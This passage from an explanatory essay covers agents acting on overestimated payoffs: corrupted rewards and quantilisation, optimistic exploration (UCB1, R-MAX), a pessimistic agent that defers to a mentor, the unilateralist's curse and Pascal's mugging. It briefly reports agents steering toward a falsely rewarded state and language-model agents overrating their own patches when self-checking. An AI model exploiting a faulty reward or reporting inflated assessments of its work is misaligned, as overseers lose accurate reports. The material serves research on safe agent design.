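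They then assumed that the reward is false in only a few states, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states are good (for example, at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1). Even so, an agent that maximises its observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/N per step, where N is the number of states. With 25 states, this is 0.96. An agent that knows rewards can be false and tries to maximise the true reward can do equally badly, because it may have no evidence about which states have false rewards.

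In the earlier table, a random overestimate caused very little loss when 99 out of 100 options were good, because it rarely fell on the bad one. Here, in the worst case, the false reward is on a bad state, and the agent goes there no matter how many good states there are. Good options therefore need to be rare for a random overestimate to cause a large loss, but not for a worst-case one.

Having many good states does help an agent that maximises less strictly. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, then stays in the state it picked. This method is called quantilisation. Let f be the largest share of states whose reward may be false, and set the threshold at 1 − √f. By the assumption about good states, at least a share √f of all states have a true reward above the threshold. The false ones therefore make up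 at most about f/√f = √f of the states the agent picks from. The agent picks a genuine state with a probability of at least 1 − √f and then earns at least 1 − √f per step, so

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √f)².

The regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of the rewards are false, but it could be as high as 0.36 if 4% are false.

They tested this on a small grid with several goal squares worth 0.9 and one square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

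| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Random choice above a threshold of 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Random choice above a threshold of 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Random choice above a threshold of 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Random choice did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs. Judging by the true rewards, the agent probably settled on the false square in roughly 15–25% of runs and earned nothing from then on.

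Softmax Q-learning also acts partly at random, but it randomises over actions instead of states. If one action leads to a good state and 50 lead to a state with a false reward, a random action will nearly always lead to the false reward. An agent that first lists the high-scoring states and then picks one at random has an even chance of picking the good state.

Picking at random works less well when good options are rare. If one option is worth 10 points and another is worthless but estimated at 12, picking at random loses 5 points on average, while picking the higher estimate loses 10. With ten such worthless options instead of one, picking at random loses about 9.1 points on average.

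A better remedy, when possible, is to check a state's reward from outside that state. Everitt and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents learn a state's reward only while they are in it, so they have nothing to check a false reward against. If the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower, the faulty sensor in the shower wouldn't affect the answer. If at most q states give false reports, a majority vote over more than 2q independent reports on a state will find its true reward. With one unreliable state, this takes three reports. The guarantee doesn't hold if the same mistake affects most of the reports, as when everyone the robot asks shares a misunderstanding.

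### Can a false belief pay?

Economists and biologists have also asked whether overestimating a payoff can be an advantage. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Optimism makes them happier in advance but leads to worse decisions. In the model, they hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over time, including the pleasure of anticipation.

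Suppose a person who invests x dollars earns 10x − x²/2. The best investment is $10, which earns $50. An optimist who thinks the formula is 11x − x²/2 invests $11, expects to earn $60.50 and actually earns $49.50. Optimism raises their expected earnings by $10.50 and lowers their actual earnings by 50 cents. Someone who believes the formula starts with 12x loses $2, so doubling the error quadruples the loss, while the extra earnings they anticipate grow roughly in proportion to the error when the error is small. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore find that a little optimism is typically worth having.

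A pessimist who thinks the formula is 9x − x²/2 invests $9 and also earns $49.50. In this example, overestimating and underestimating reduce actual earnings by the same amount. Optimism's only advantage is the pleasure of anticipation, which is no benefit to a program whose only goal is its actual return.

The loss is small because earnings change very little when the investment is close to the best amount. The loss can be larger when an agent chooses among separate options. For example, an agent that overestimates a worthless option by 12 points can choose it over an option worth 10 points and earn nothing. Brunnermeier and Parker's model also limits how wrong people's beliefs can be. A person can exaggerate the chance that a lottery ticket will win, but can't believe that she will win without a ticket. Planners can make that second mistake when they aim for states they can't reach.

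In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) find that overconfidence can be an advantage whether or not the individual enjoys the belief. In their model, two individuals can claim a resource, and their abilities determine who would win a fight over it. Overconfident individuals do best if the resource is valuable enough compared with what they lose by competing for it.

A small example shows why. Suppose the resource is worth 100 points, a fight costs each side 60, and the rival claims the resource half the time. An individual with a 40% chance of winning a fight can expect

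0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 100 − 60) = 40

points from making a claim. If it claims only when it believes it is the stronger, an accurate belief will make it hold back and earn nothing. An overconfident individual will make the claim and earn 40 points on average. If a fight cost 160 points instead, the same claim would lose 10 points on average, and overconfidence would be harmful.

But an individual that knows its chance is 40% can do the same calculation and make the claim anyway. McKay and Efferson (2010) raise this kind of objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. Error management theory holds that evolution favours biases that avoid the more harmful of two mistakes. They point out that the theory often leaves "bias" undefined. If it means only a tendency to act in a certain way, the theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each outcome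 by its probability. The fact that one mistake is more harmful than the other then justifies a biased action, but not a biased belief.

McKay and Dennett had earlier argued, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), that positive illusions are adaptive in themselves, and not just by-products of a useful system for forming beliefs. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), also allow that false beliefs can be useful. They distinguish biases in belief from biases in outcomes, and write that "outcome biases are suboptimal, yet cognitive biases can be optimal". But they find serious gaps in the explanations based on overestimating one's chances in conflicts or deceiving oneself to deceive others.

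A false belief can help when an agent can't change the rule that turns its beliefs into actions. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue that humans would have needed to evolve biases to behave adaptively. For example, an agent that accepts a $100 repair job only if it believes its chance of success is above 50% will wrongly decline a job that costs $20 and has a 30% chance of success. Raising all its estimates by 25 percentage points corrects this mistake, but the agent will then accept a job that costs $45 and has the same 30% chance, which loses $15 on average. An agent that estimates its chances accurately and compares the expected payment with the cost gets both decisions right.

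Engineers can usually change a program's decision rule, so they have less need to give it false beliefs. A pessimistic agent can subtract a penalty from each estimate when it compares options but keep the original estimate as its forecast. For example, if its unbiased estimates are 60 points for one route and 50 for another, with penalties of 25 and 5, the adjusted scores are 35 and 45. The agent takes the second route and still forecasts 50 points.

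## Does experience correct a false belief in a large payoff?

Experience usually corrects an overestimate if the agent can try the option many times, survive its failures and see what it earned. Experience often leaves an underestimate in place, because an agent that rates an option poorly has no reason to try it. An agent that learns by acting may therefore do better with estimates that are too high than too low, although pessimism is often safer when an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

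### Overrated and underrated options

Suppose the cart has a safe route that earns 0.5 points a round and a new route that earns either 1 point or nothing. The new route succeeds 30% of the time, but the software starts with an estimate of 90%. It holds this belief as firmly as if it had already seen nine successes and one failure, which statisticians write as a Beta(9,1) prior. After n real trips with s successes, its estimate is

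(9 + s)/(10 + n).

The cart takes the new route because 0.9 is more than 0.5. After 20 trips it will have had about six successes, so the estimate falls to 15/30, or 0.5, and the cart goes back to the safe route. Each trip earned 0.2 points less on average than the safe route would have, so the cart loses about 4 points in total. The estimate is still above the true figure of 0.3, but the error no longer affects the choice.

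Now suppose the new route succeeds 90% of the time and the software's estimate is 30%. The cart never takes the route, so it collects no data that would contradict the estimate. It forgoes 0.4 points a round, or 40 points over 100 rounds.

| Rounds | Average cost of overrating the bad route | Average cost of underrating the good route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 40 |
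| 1,000 | 4 | 400 |

In a single round, underrating loses twice as much reward as overrating only because the good route in this example is further from 0.5 than the bad one. The rest of the difference comes from learning.

A high starting estimate also makes the cart less likely to abandon a good option after bad luck. Suppose the new route succeeds 60% of the time, and the cart abandons it for good once the estimate falls to 0.5. If the software starts with the correct estimate, held as firmly as before, the cart abandons the route once it has had two more failures than successes. The chance of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If the software starts at 0.9, abandoning the route takes eight more failures than successes, and the chance falls to (0.4/0.6)⁸, or 4%.

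### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this lasting underestimation the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They showed that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. A learner can therefore appear risk-averse even if its only goal is a high average return. Learning more slowly or less precisely weakens the bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are poor.

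Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that a learner can underestimate an option by trying it less often after bad results, even without avoiding it completely. In his example, a learner tries something twice, then ten more times if the average so far is good, but only once more if it is bad. Suppose the cart does this with an aisle whose reward averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 20. If the first two trips average 70, ten more trips bring the average down to about 53. If they average 30, one more trip brings it up only to about 37. Across all such learners, the final estimates average 47.2 points, and about 59% of the learners underestimate the aisle.

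Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their sample, are right on average, but more than half of them can still end up with estimates below the true average for such options. Learners with a good first impression collect a lot of data, and some of them then change their minds, but those with a bad first impression collect little, so few of them do. A minority with very high estimates raises the average estimate to the true average.

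Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* for experiments that collect more data where early results look promising. A clinical trial that does this will tend to underestimate the effect of every treatment. The highest estimate can still be too high, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Suppose two aisles each give 60 or 40 points with equal probability, so the true average is 50. The cart tries both once, then tries the better-looking one again, and estimates each aisle by its average score. On average, the estimate for each aisle is 48.75, which is too low, while the higher of the two estimates is 53.75, which is too high.

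Studies of people offer some evidence of the effect. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin (2016) in which executives who had been through a bankruptcy or another financial shock at an earlier employer later took on less debt and invested less. Too little experience of risks that pay off could explain this, but so could a lasting fear of losses. Another study, by Fetchenhauer and Dunning, found that people underestimated how trustworthy others were. This is consistent with the effect, because people who don't trust others never find out who would have deserved their trust.

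### Upper confidence bounds

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a principle for avoiding such lasting underestimates. The agent scores each option by the highest value that its data make plausible, and picks the highest score. Lai and Robbins proposed the idea in 1985, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published a simple version, UCB1, in 2002. It applies when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

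1. Try every option once.
2. Score each option as V + √(3 ln t / (2n)), where V is its average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it and t is the number of the current round.
3. Take the option with the highest score, record the reward and return to step 2.

This is the formula in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), and other textbooks use slightly different constants. Suppose that after 100 rounds the cart has taken route A 90 times, with an average of 0.5, and route B 10 times, with an average of 0.2. Route A then scores 0.78 and route B scores 1.03, so the cart takes B next. If B's average stays at 0.2, its score falls below A's after about a dozen more trips. The software's forecast for B is 0.2 throughout, because the bonus affects only the choice of route.

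The bonus also corrects underestimates. While the cart doesn't choose B, ln t keeps growing and n stays the same, so B's score rises until the cart tries it again.

A short argument shows why optimism limits regret. Let b be the best option and c the one the agent chooses, and suppose every estimate V is within its bonus u of the true value μ. Then

μ_b ≤ V_b + u_b ≤ V_c + u_c ≤ μ_c + 2u_c.

The middle step holds because c has the highest score. The regret in that round is therefore at most 2u_c, the full width of the range of plausible values for the chosen option, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also shows. The regret can be large only if the agent knows little about c, and the agent learns more about c by trying it. With a fixed dataset, u_c never shrinks, which is why Buckman and colleagues recommend pessimism in that setting.

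If c is worse than the best option by Δ, the agent stops choosing it once 2u_c is less than Δ. Substituting the formula for the bonus gives at most about 6 ln T/Δ² tries in T rounds, plus a small allowance for estimates that miss by more than their bonus. For a route that is 0.2 worse, the limit is about 1,380 tries in 10,000 rounds, which would lose 276 points compared with always taking the best route. Always taking the worse route would lose 2,000. Over 100 rounds, the limit is uninformative because it is 691 tries, more than the number of rounds.

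According to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014), UCB1's regret grows as slowly as possible in the long run, apart from a constant factor. But this guarantee assumes that each option's average reward never changes, that the agent observes its rewards correctly and that no choice affects which options are available later.

### R-MAX

In most planning problems, an action does affect what the agent can do next. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, extended optimism to this case. Their agent keeps a complete model of its environment and at first assumes that every action in every situation earns the largest possible reward. It then repeats three steps:

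1. Find the best plan according to the model.
2. Carry it out and record what happens.
3. Once an action has had a set number of tries in some situation, replace the optimistic assumption about it with the recorded results.

Suppose no step can earn more than 10 points. The cart has found a loop that earns 6 points a step, or 120 points in 20 steps. An unexplored corridor is four steps away, and the drive there earns nothing. The model predicts the maximum for each of the remaining 16 steps, or 16 × 10 = 160 points, so the cart goes to the corridor. If the corridor turns out to earn only 2 points a step, the prediction falls to 32 and the cart returns to its loop.

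R-MAX works because its optimistic model almost never underestimates the return of the best plan. If the agent's chosen plan uses only known actions, its predicted return is about right, so the plan is nearly as good as the best one. If the plan includes an unknown action, the agent may get less reward than predicted, but it learns about that action by trying it, and this can happen only a limited number of times. The grid that Buckman and colleagues used has 256 combinations of square and move, so if each becomes known after 50 tries, none are left unknown after 12,800 tries of unknown actions.

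Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent's average reward gets close to the best possible within a number of steps that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. The agent must know the maximum reward and which of a finite number of situations it is in. It also needs enough time for a good policy to reach its usual average. Such guarantees mostly don't cover environments with traps, where one bad action can make every good outcome unreachable.

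### When the first failure is final

Experience can't correct an overestimate if the first failure permanently stops the agent. If the new route wrecks the cart on the first trip, the agent loses all the remaining points, or 50 over 100 rounds, instead of 4. Even a small risk per trip adds up. If the agent needs 20 trips to correct its estimate and each trip has a 5% chance of wrecking the cart, there is a 64% chance of a wreck within those 20 trips.

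In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. They proved that if the real environment offers no way of earning almost maximal rewards forever, such an agent will explore so thoroughly that it is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. By incapacitated, they mean that it has lost even the ability to destroy itself.

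The proof starts from the fact that, however often the agent has tried a plan, its experience is consistent with a possible world in which one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. To do well in that world too, the agent has to keep trying every plan, including any that might destroy it. If each try of such a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 tries 37% of the time and 1,000 tries about 0.004% of the time.

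One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on a lot.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and few engineers need an agent that eventually does well in every possible world. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability may sensibly stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. Trying it at the first step is worthwhile because there is a 25% chance that it already gives the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it raises the average value per step from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance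 that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. The average value per step of trying again is then less than 0.46, so the agent gives up for good and accepts a small chance of missing out.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert, who acts for the agent on request when the agent expects to learn a lot. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with pessimism. Its agent assigns a probability to every world model it considers. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models.

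Suppose the known route earns 0.5 in every model. The shortcut earns 0.9 in a model with 90% probability, 0.7 in a second with 6%, and 0 in a third with 4%, in which a shelf falls on the cart. If β is 95%, the agent considers only the two most likely models, so the shortcut's worst case is 0.7 and the cart takes it. If β is 99%, the agent also considers the third model, so the worst case is 0 and the cart stays on the known route.

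Pessimism alone would leave many good options untried, so the agent sometimes asks the mentor for help. To decide when, it samples one world model and one mentor model according to their probabilities. It lets the mentor act if the agent's worst case is zero, or if the mentor would do better in the sampled world than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

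Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, within broad limits on how hard it is to recognise, there is a possible world that matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever after. No experience before the event can rule this world out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, the worst-case reward for causing the event is zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor, even if the engineers never listed the event as a disaster to avoid.

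The chance that the agent ever causes the event on its own initiative is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world model and c is the probability of its disastrous twin relative to w. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise w, and β could then be somewhat lower.

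This protection also makes the agent avoid new good events, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating a disaster that has already happened once. The calculations are practical only with very simple sets of world models. Cohen and Hutter mention that Gaskett (2003) found in experiments that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They also can't guarantee that the agent will do well within a given time. For example, if an agent faces two identical chutes, one of which it can never leave once inside, it has at best an even chance of avoiding that one on its first choice.

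### Feedback that repeats the error

Trying an option also fails to correct an overestimate if the feedback contains the same error. In the first example, the new route succeeded 30% of the time, but the software's estimate was 90%. If a faulty counter also reports success on 90% of trips, the estimate is still 90% after 100 trips, with less uncertainty around it. The cart has lost 20 points and will keep losing 0.2 points a round. Everitt and colleagues' household robot has this problem with the short-circuited sensor in the shower.

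A less serious fault only slows the correction. Suppose the counter records a share q of failures as successes, so that the reported success rate is 0.3 + 0.7q. If q is 20%, the reported rate is 44%, and the cart stops taking the route after about 67 trips instead of 20, losing about 13 points. If q is above 2/7, or about 29%, the reported rate exceeds 50% and the estimate will tend to stay above the safe route's, however many trips the cart makes.

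The overrated patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study suggest that language-model agents may get this kind of feedback when they check their own work. Running the hidden tests would have given those agents independent evidence.

### Situations that occur only once

An agent that explores gives up some reward now in exchange for better decisions later. Suppose an untried route is equally likely to give 0.9 points every round or nothing every round. Its average is 0.45, slightly less than the safe route's 0.5. If the cart has only one round left, it should take the safe route. If it has two, it should try the new route first, because it can then choose the better route for the second round. This earns 0.45 + 0.7 = 1.15 points on average, compared with 1 point for taking the safe route twice. With 100 rounds, the averages are about 70 and 50.

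An optimistic bonus is therefore a poor guide to a decision that won't recur. The agent can't use what it learns, so any reward it loses by overestimating an option brings no later benefit. Experience from similar decisions can still help, but only if the agent recognises them as similar.

### The unilateralist's curse

The danger grows when many agents face the same one-off decision and any of them can act alone. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and released one or two dozen. They multiplied into one of the country's worst pests.

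Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this as an example of what they call the unilateralist's curse. Several agents want to do what is best for everyone, and each acts if its own estimate of an action's value is positive. The agent with the highest estimate then decides for all of them, as in the winner's curse. If the action is harmful and each of N agents has an independent chance p of judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one acts is

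1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 2%, the chance is 2% for one agent, about 18% for ten and about 87% for 100. The formula assumes the agents' errors are independent. The table also gives the chance when their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and when all the agents make exactly the same error.

| Agents | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
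| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 36% | 2% |

Shared errors make it less likely that any agent acts wrongly, but harder for the group to catch a mistake. If ten agents' errors are independent, the chance that a majority would approve the harmful action is less than one in 10 million. If their errors are identical, the chance is 2%, the same as if one agent decided alone.

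The remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose include voting, pooling information, and deferring to an existing law or institution. If the agents can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate before acting. When true values and errors are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1.

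The curse reverses if any single agent can block an action. The most pessimistic agent then decides, and the group misses good opportunities. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example, although many vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistaken estimates.

They also concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But the historical record is hard to interpret, because people may remember the successes better than the failures. The curse could also have been useful in the past only because it offset too much deference to authority.

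Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the damage small. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing even if it might have side effects, because later trials exist to find them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where there may be no later check.

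## What happens when the supposed payoff is enormous and improbable?

An agent that maximises expected value will give up a guaranteed gain for a very improbable one if it believes the improbable one is large enough. If that belief is false, experience is unlikely to correct it, because the agent expects to lose almost every time and so learns almost nothing from each loss.

Suppose the warehouse cart can either earn a guaranteed 100 points or try for a payoff that it estimates at M points, with probability p. It gives up the guaranteed points once p × M is more than 100. If p is one in a million, any estimated payoff above 100 million points is enough.

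If the payoff doesn't exist, the cart will have given up a million points after 10,000 tries and won nothing. But even if the payoff were as the cart believes, it would have had a 99% chance of losing all 10,000 times. An agent that initially gave the payoff a 50% chance of being real would now give it a 49.75% chance. Lowering this to 5% would take about 2.9 million losses, whereas the cart that overrated a new route in an earlier example went back to its safe route after 20 trips.

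Small errors in p also matter more here. An agent that believes p is one in a million when it is really one in a billion is wrong by less than 0.0001 percentage points, but it overestimates the value of the gamble a thousandfold. The optimizer's curse can make this much worse. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good gambles, and the errors in the base-10 logarithms of its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. It will typically overestimate the gamble it picks by a factor of about 30 million (10^7.5).

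### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he isn't paid. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

Yudkowsky raises the problem for Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. If the shortest program that describes a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis has a prior probability of about 2^(−K), regardless of how much time or memory the program would need to run. Ten more bits make a hypothesis about 1,000 times less likely, but they can multiply the number of lives at stake by a factor too large to write out in ordinary digits.

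The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky thinks the wager fails because the infinite rewards of many possible gods cancel out. With finite numbers, the cancellation would have to be exact. One commenter asked why paying the mugger should save lives rather than cost them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance, and that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability is enough to favor paying.

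Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with a reward. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers magic in return for the wallet, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and he gives up only one, so he hands over his wallet.

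*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) points out that an agent can avoid the first version by committing itself to ignore all threats. This doesn't help with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a trade.

### Expected utilities that never settle

An agent may not be able to calculate an expected value if the possible payoffs have no upper bound. Suppose a payoff of 2 has a probability of 1/2, a payoff of 4 has a probability of 1/4, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total grows without limit.

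A theorem by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that a broad class of ideal agents has this problem. It makes four assumptions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce.
2. The probabilities don't fall too fast. Some computable formula gives each program a positive number that is no higher than its environment's probability.
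3. Utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, depends only on what the agent perceives.
4. Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee more than any given amount.

The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops. As n increases, this number exceeds every computable function of n infinitely often. For each program that prints such a number, some environment fits everything the agent has seen so far and then gives the agent at least that much utility. By the second assumption, one divided by that environment's probability stays below a computable function. Utility multiplied by probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, so the sum of these products can't converge to a finite number.

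The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies. More experience doesn't help, because the theorem holds after any finite number of observations. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives an earlier and simpler version, in which a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

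De Blanc considers the third assumption the most open to question, because most people care about their families and not just about their perceptions of them. Without it, the result depends on the utility function. Other ways to avoid the result are to consider fewer environments, to use a utility function that no program can compute, or to limit utility, which may be simplest.

### The case for taking the gamble

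Some philosophers argue that refusing all such gambles is worse than accepting them. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each multiplying the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
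|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a big enough payoff is better than any certain gain. Under a timid theory, even an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff sometimes fails to make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

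*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless option, at least for moral choices. In its example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria or to fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

He argues that anyone who rejects this conclusion has to let distant events affect their choices. For example, suppose each extra happy life adds less value when there have already been many. Whether to fund the research could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, although the donor can't affect them.

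The main objection is that the conclusion seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Bradley Monton objects that people don't live long enough for such gambles to pay off. Someone who took a one-in-a-million gamble every day for 80 years would have about a 3% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson answers that moral choices involve many people, whose gains and losses average out. This works if the gambles are independent. But the research in his example can succeed only if the universe has a particular structure, and every donor loses if it doesn't.

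Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness also conflicts with plausible principles for comparing gambles, and that it implies any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, outweighs every finite gain. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also finds it untenable to ban all gambles on enormous, improbable payoffs. But he suggests that people who dislike these gambles should adopt an intermediate position, in which an agent may have no preference between some pairs of options.

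These arguments concern what to do once the probabilities are known. An agent could accept Wilkinson's conclusion and still refuse the mugger because it distrusts its own probability estimate.

### Lower probabilities for larger promises

Bostrom's Pascal has a good answer at first. He estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he will bring 20,000. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning.

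If the probability falls with the square of the promise, a promise of 20,000 livres has a one in 40 million chance of being kept. It is worth 0.0005 livres on average, compared with 0.1 for the smaller one, so a larger promise makes the offer worse. If the probability falls in proportion to the promise, every offer is worth 0.1 livres. If it falls more slowly than that, a large enough promise will always make the offer worth accepting.

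The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If an event affects a huge number of people, very few of them can control it, so anyone who seems to control it should doubt that they do.

The drawback is that the agent may ignore good evidence. Suppose it starts with a probability of one in 10^100 that it can save 10^100 lives. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of hallucinating, nothing it sees can make the claim more than about a billion times as likely as before. It would then refuse to act even if the opportunity were real. Yudkowsky later raised this kind of objection.

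Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. But an agent that did this might conclude that distant galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation. Penalties tied to the size of the payoff can avoid de Blanc's theorem by breaking its second assumption.

### Karnofsky's argument

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky argued on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that people shouldn't take estimates of enormous value literally, even if the estimates are unbiased. A rough estimate is weak evidence, so it should barely change what someone already believed about how much good such options do.

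The Bayesian shrinkage formula shows how this can defeat a mugger. Suppose the true values of options have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of V has an error with a standard deviation that is also V. The corrected estimate is

V/(1 + V²).

This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so larger claims should affect the choice less.

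The corrected estimate depends on how fast the error grows with the claimed payoff, V. If the error's standard deviation is the square root of V, the corrected estimate levels off near 1. If the standard deviation is always 1, the corrected estimate is V/2, so a large enough claim can again determine the choice.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the prior. Under a normal prior, the chance of a true value above 10 is about one in 10^23. If such opportunities are really one in a million, an agent with that prior will wrongly dismiss nearly all of them. The argument is therefore strongest for types of option with a long record of results, such as established charities, and weakest for unprecedented ones.

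*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent could treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that this may be principled, because very small probabilities may break an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. But on its account, the choice of threshold remains somewhat arbitrary.

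The answer can also depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent ignores any possibility with a chance below one in a million, and a trip has a one-in-100,000 chance of wrecking the cart. If the agent lists 100 separate causes of a wreck, each with a chance of one in 10 million, it ignores them all. Over 100,000 trips, the chance of at least one wreck is about 63%.

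Another argument for a threshold is that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a sensible rule must allow small errors. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would then need a margin of error too, so anyone who may ignore probabilities below ε may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on up to 1.

A threshold also doesn't protect against larger errors. If the agent believes a worthless gamble has a one-in-1,000 chance of paying off, a threshold of one in a million won't stop the agent from taking it.

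### Bounded utility

If utility can't exceed a million points, a payoff with a chance below one in 10,000 can never outweigh a guaranteed 100 points. This only works if the limit is low enough. With a limit of 10^18 happy days, Pascal could still have accepted the mugger's offer.

Beckstead and Thomas show that agents that maximise expected value can avoid recklessness only if value has a limit, and that this limit makes them timid. If years beyond the first million have no value, the dying person stops after six trades, rejecting nine million more years to avoid lowering her chance of getting any by 0.1 percentage points.

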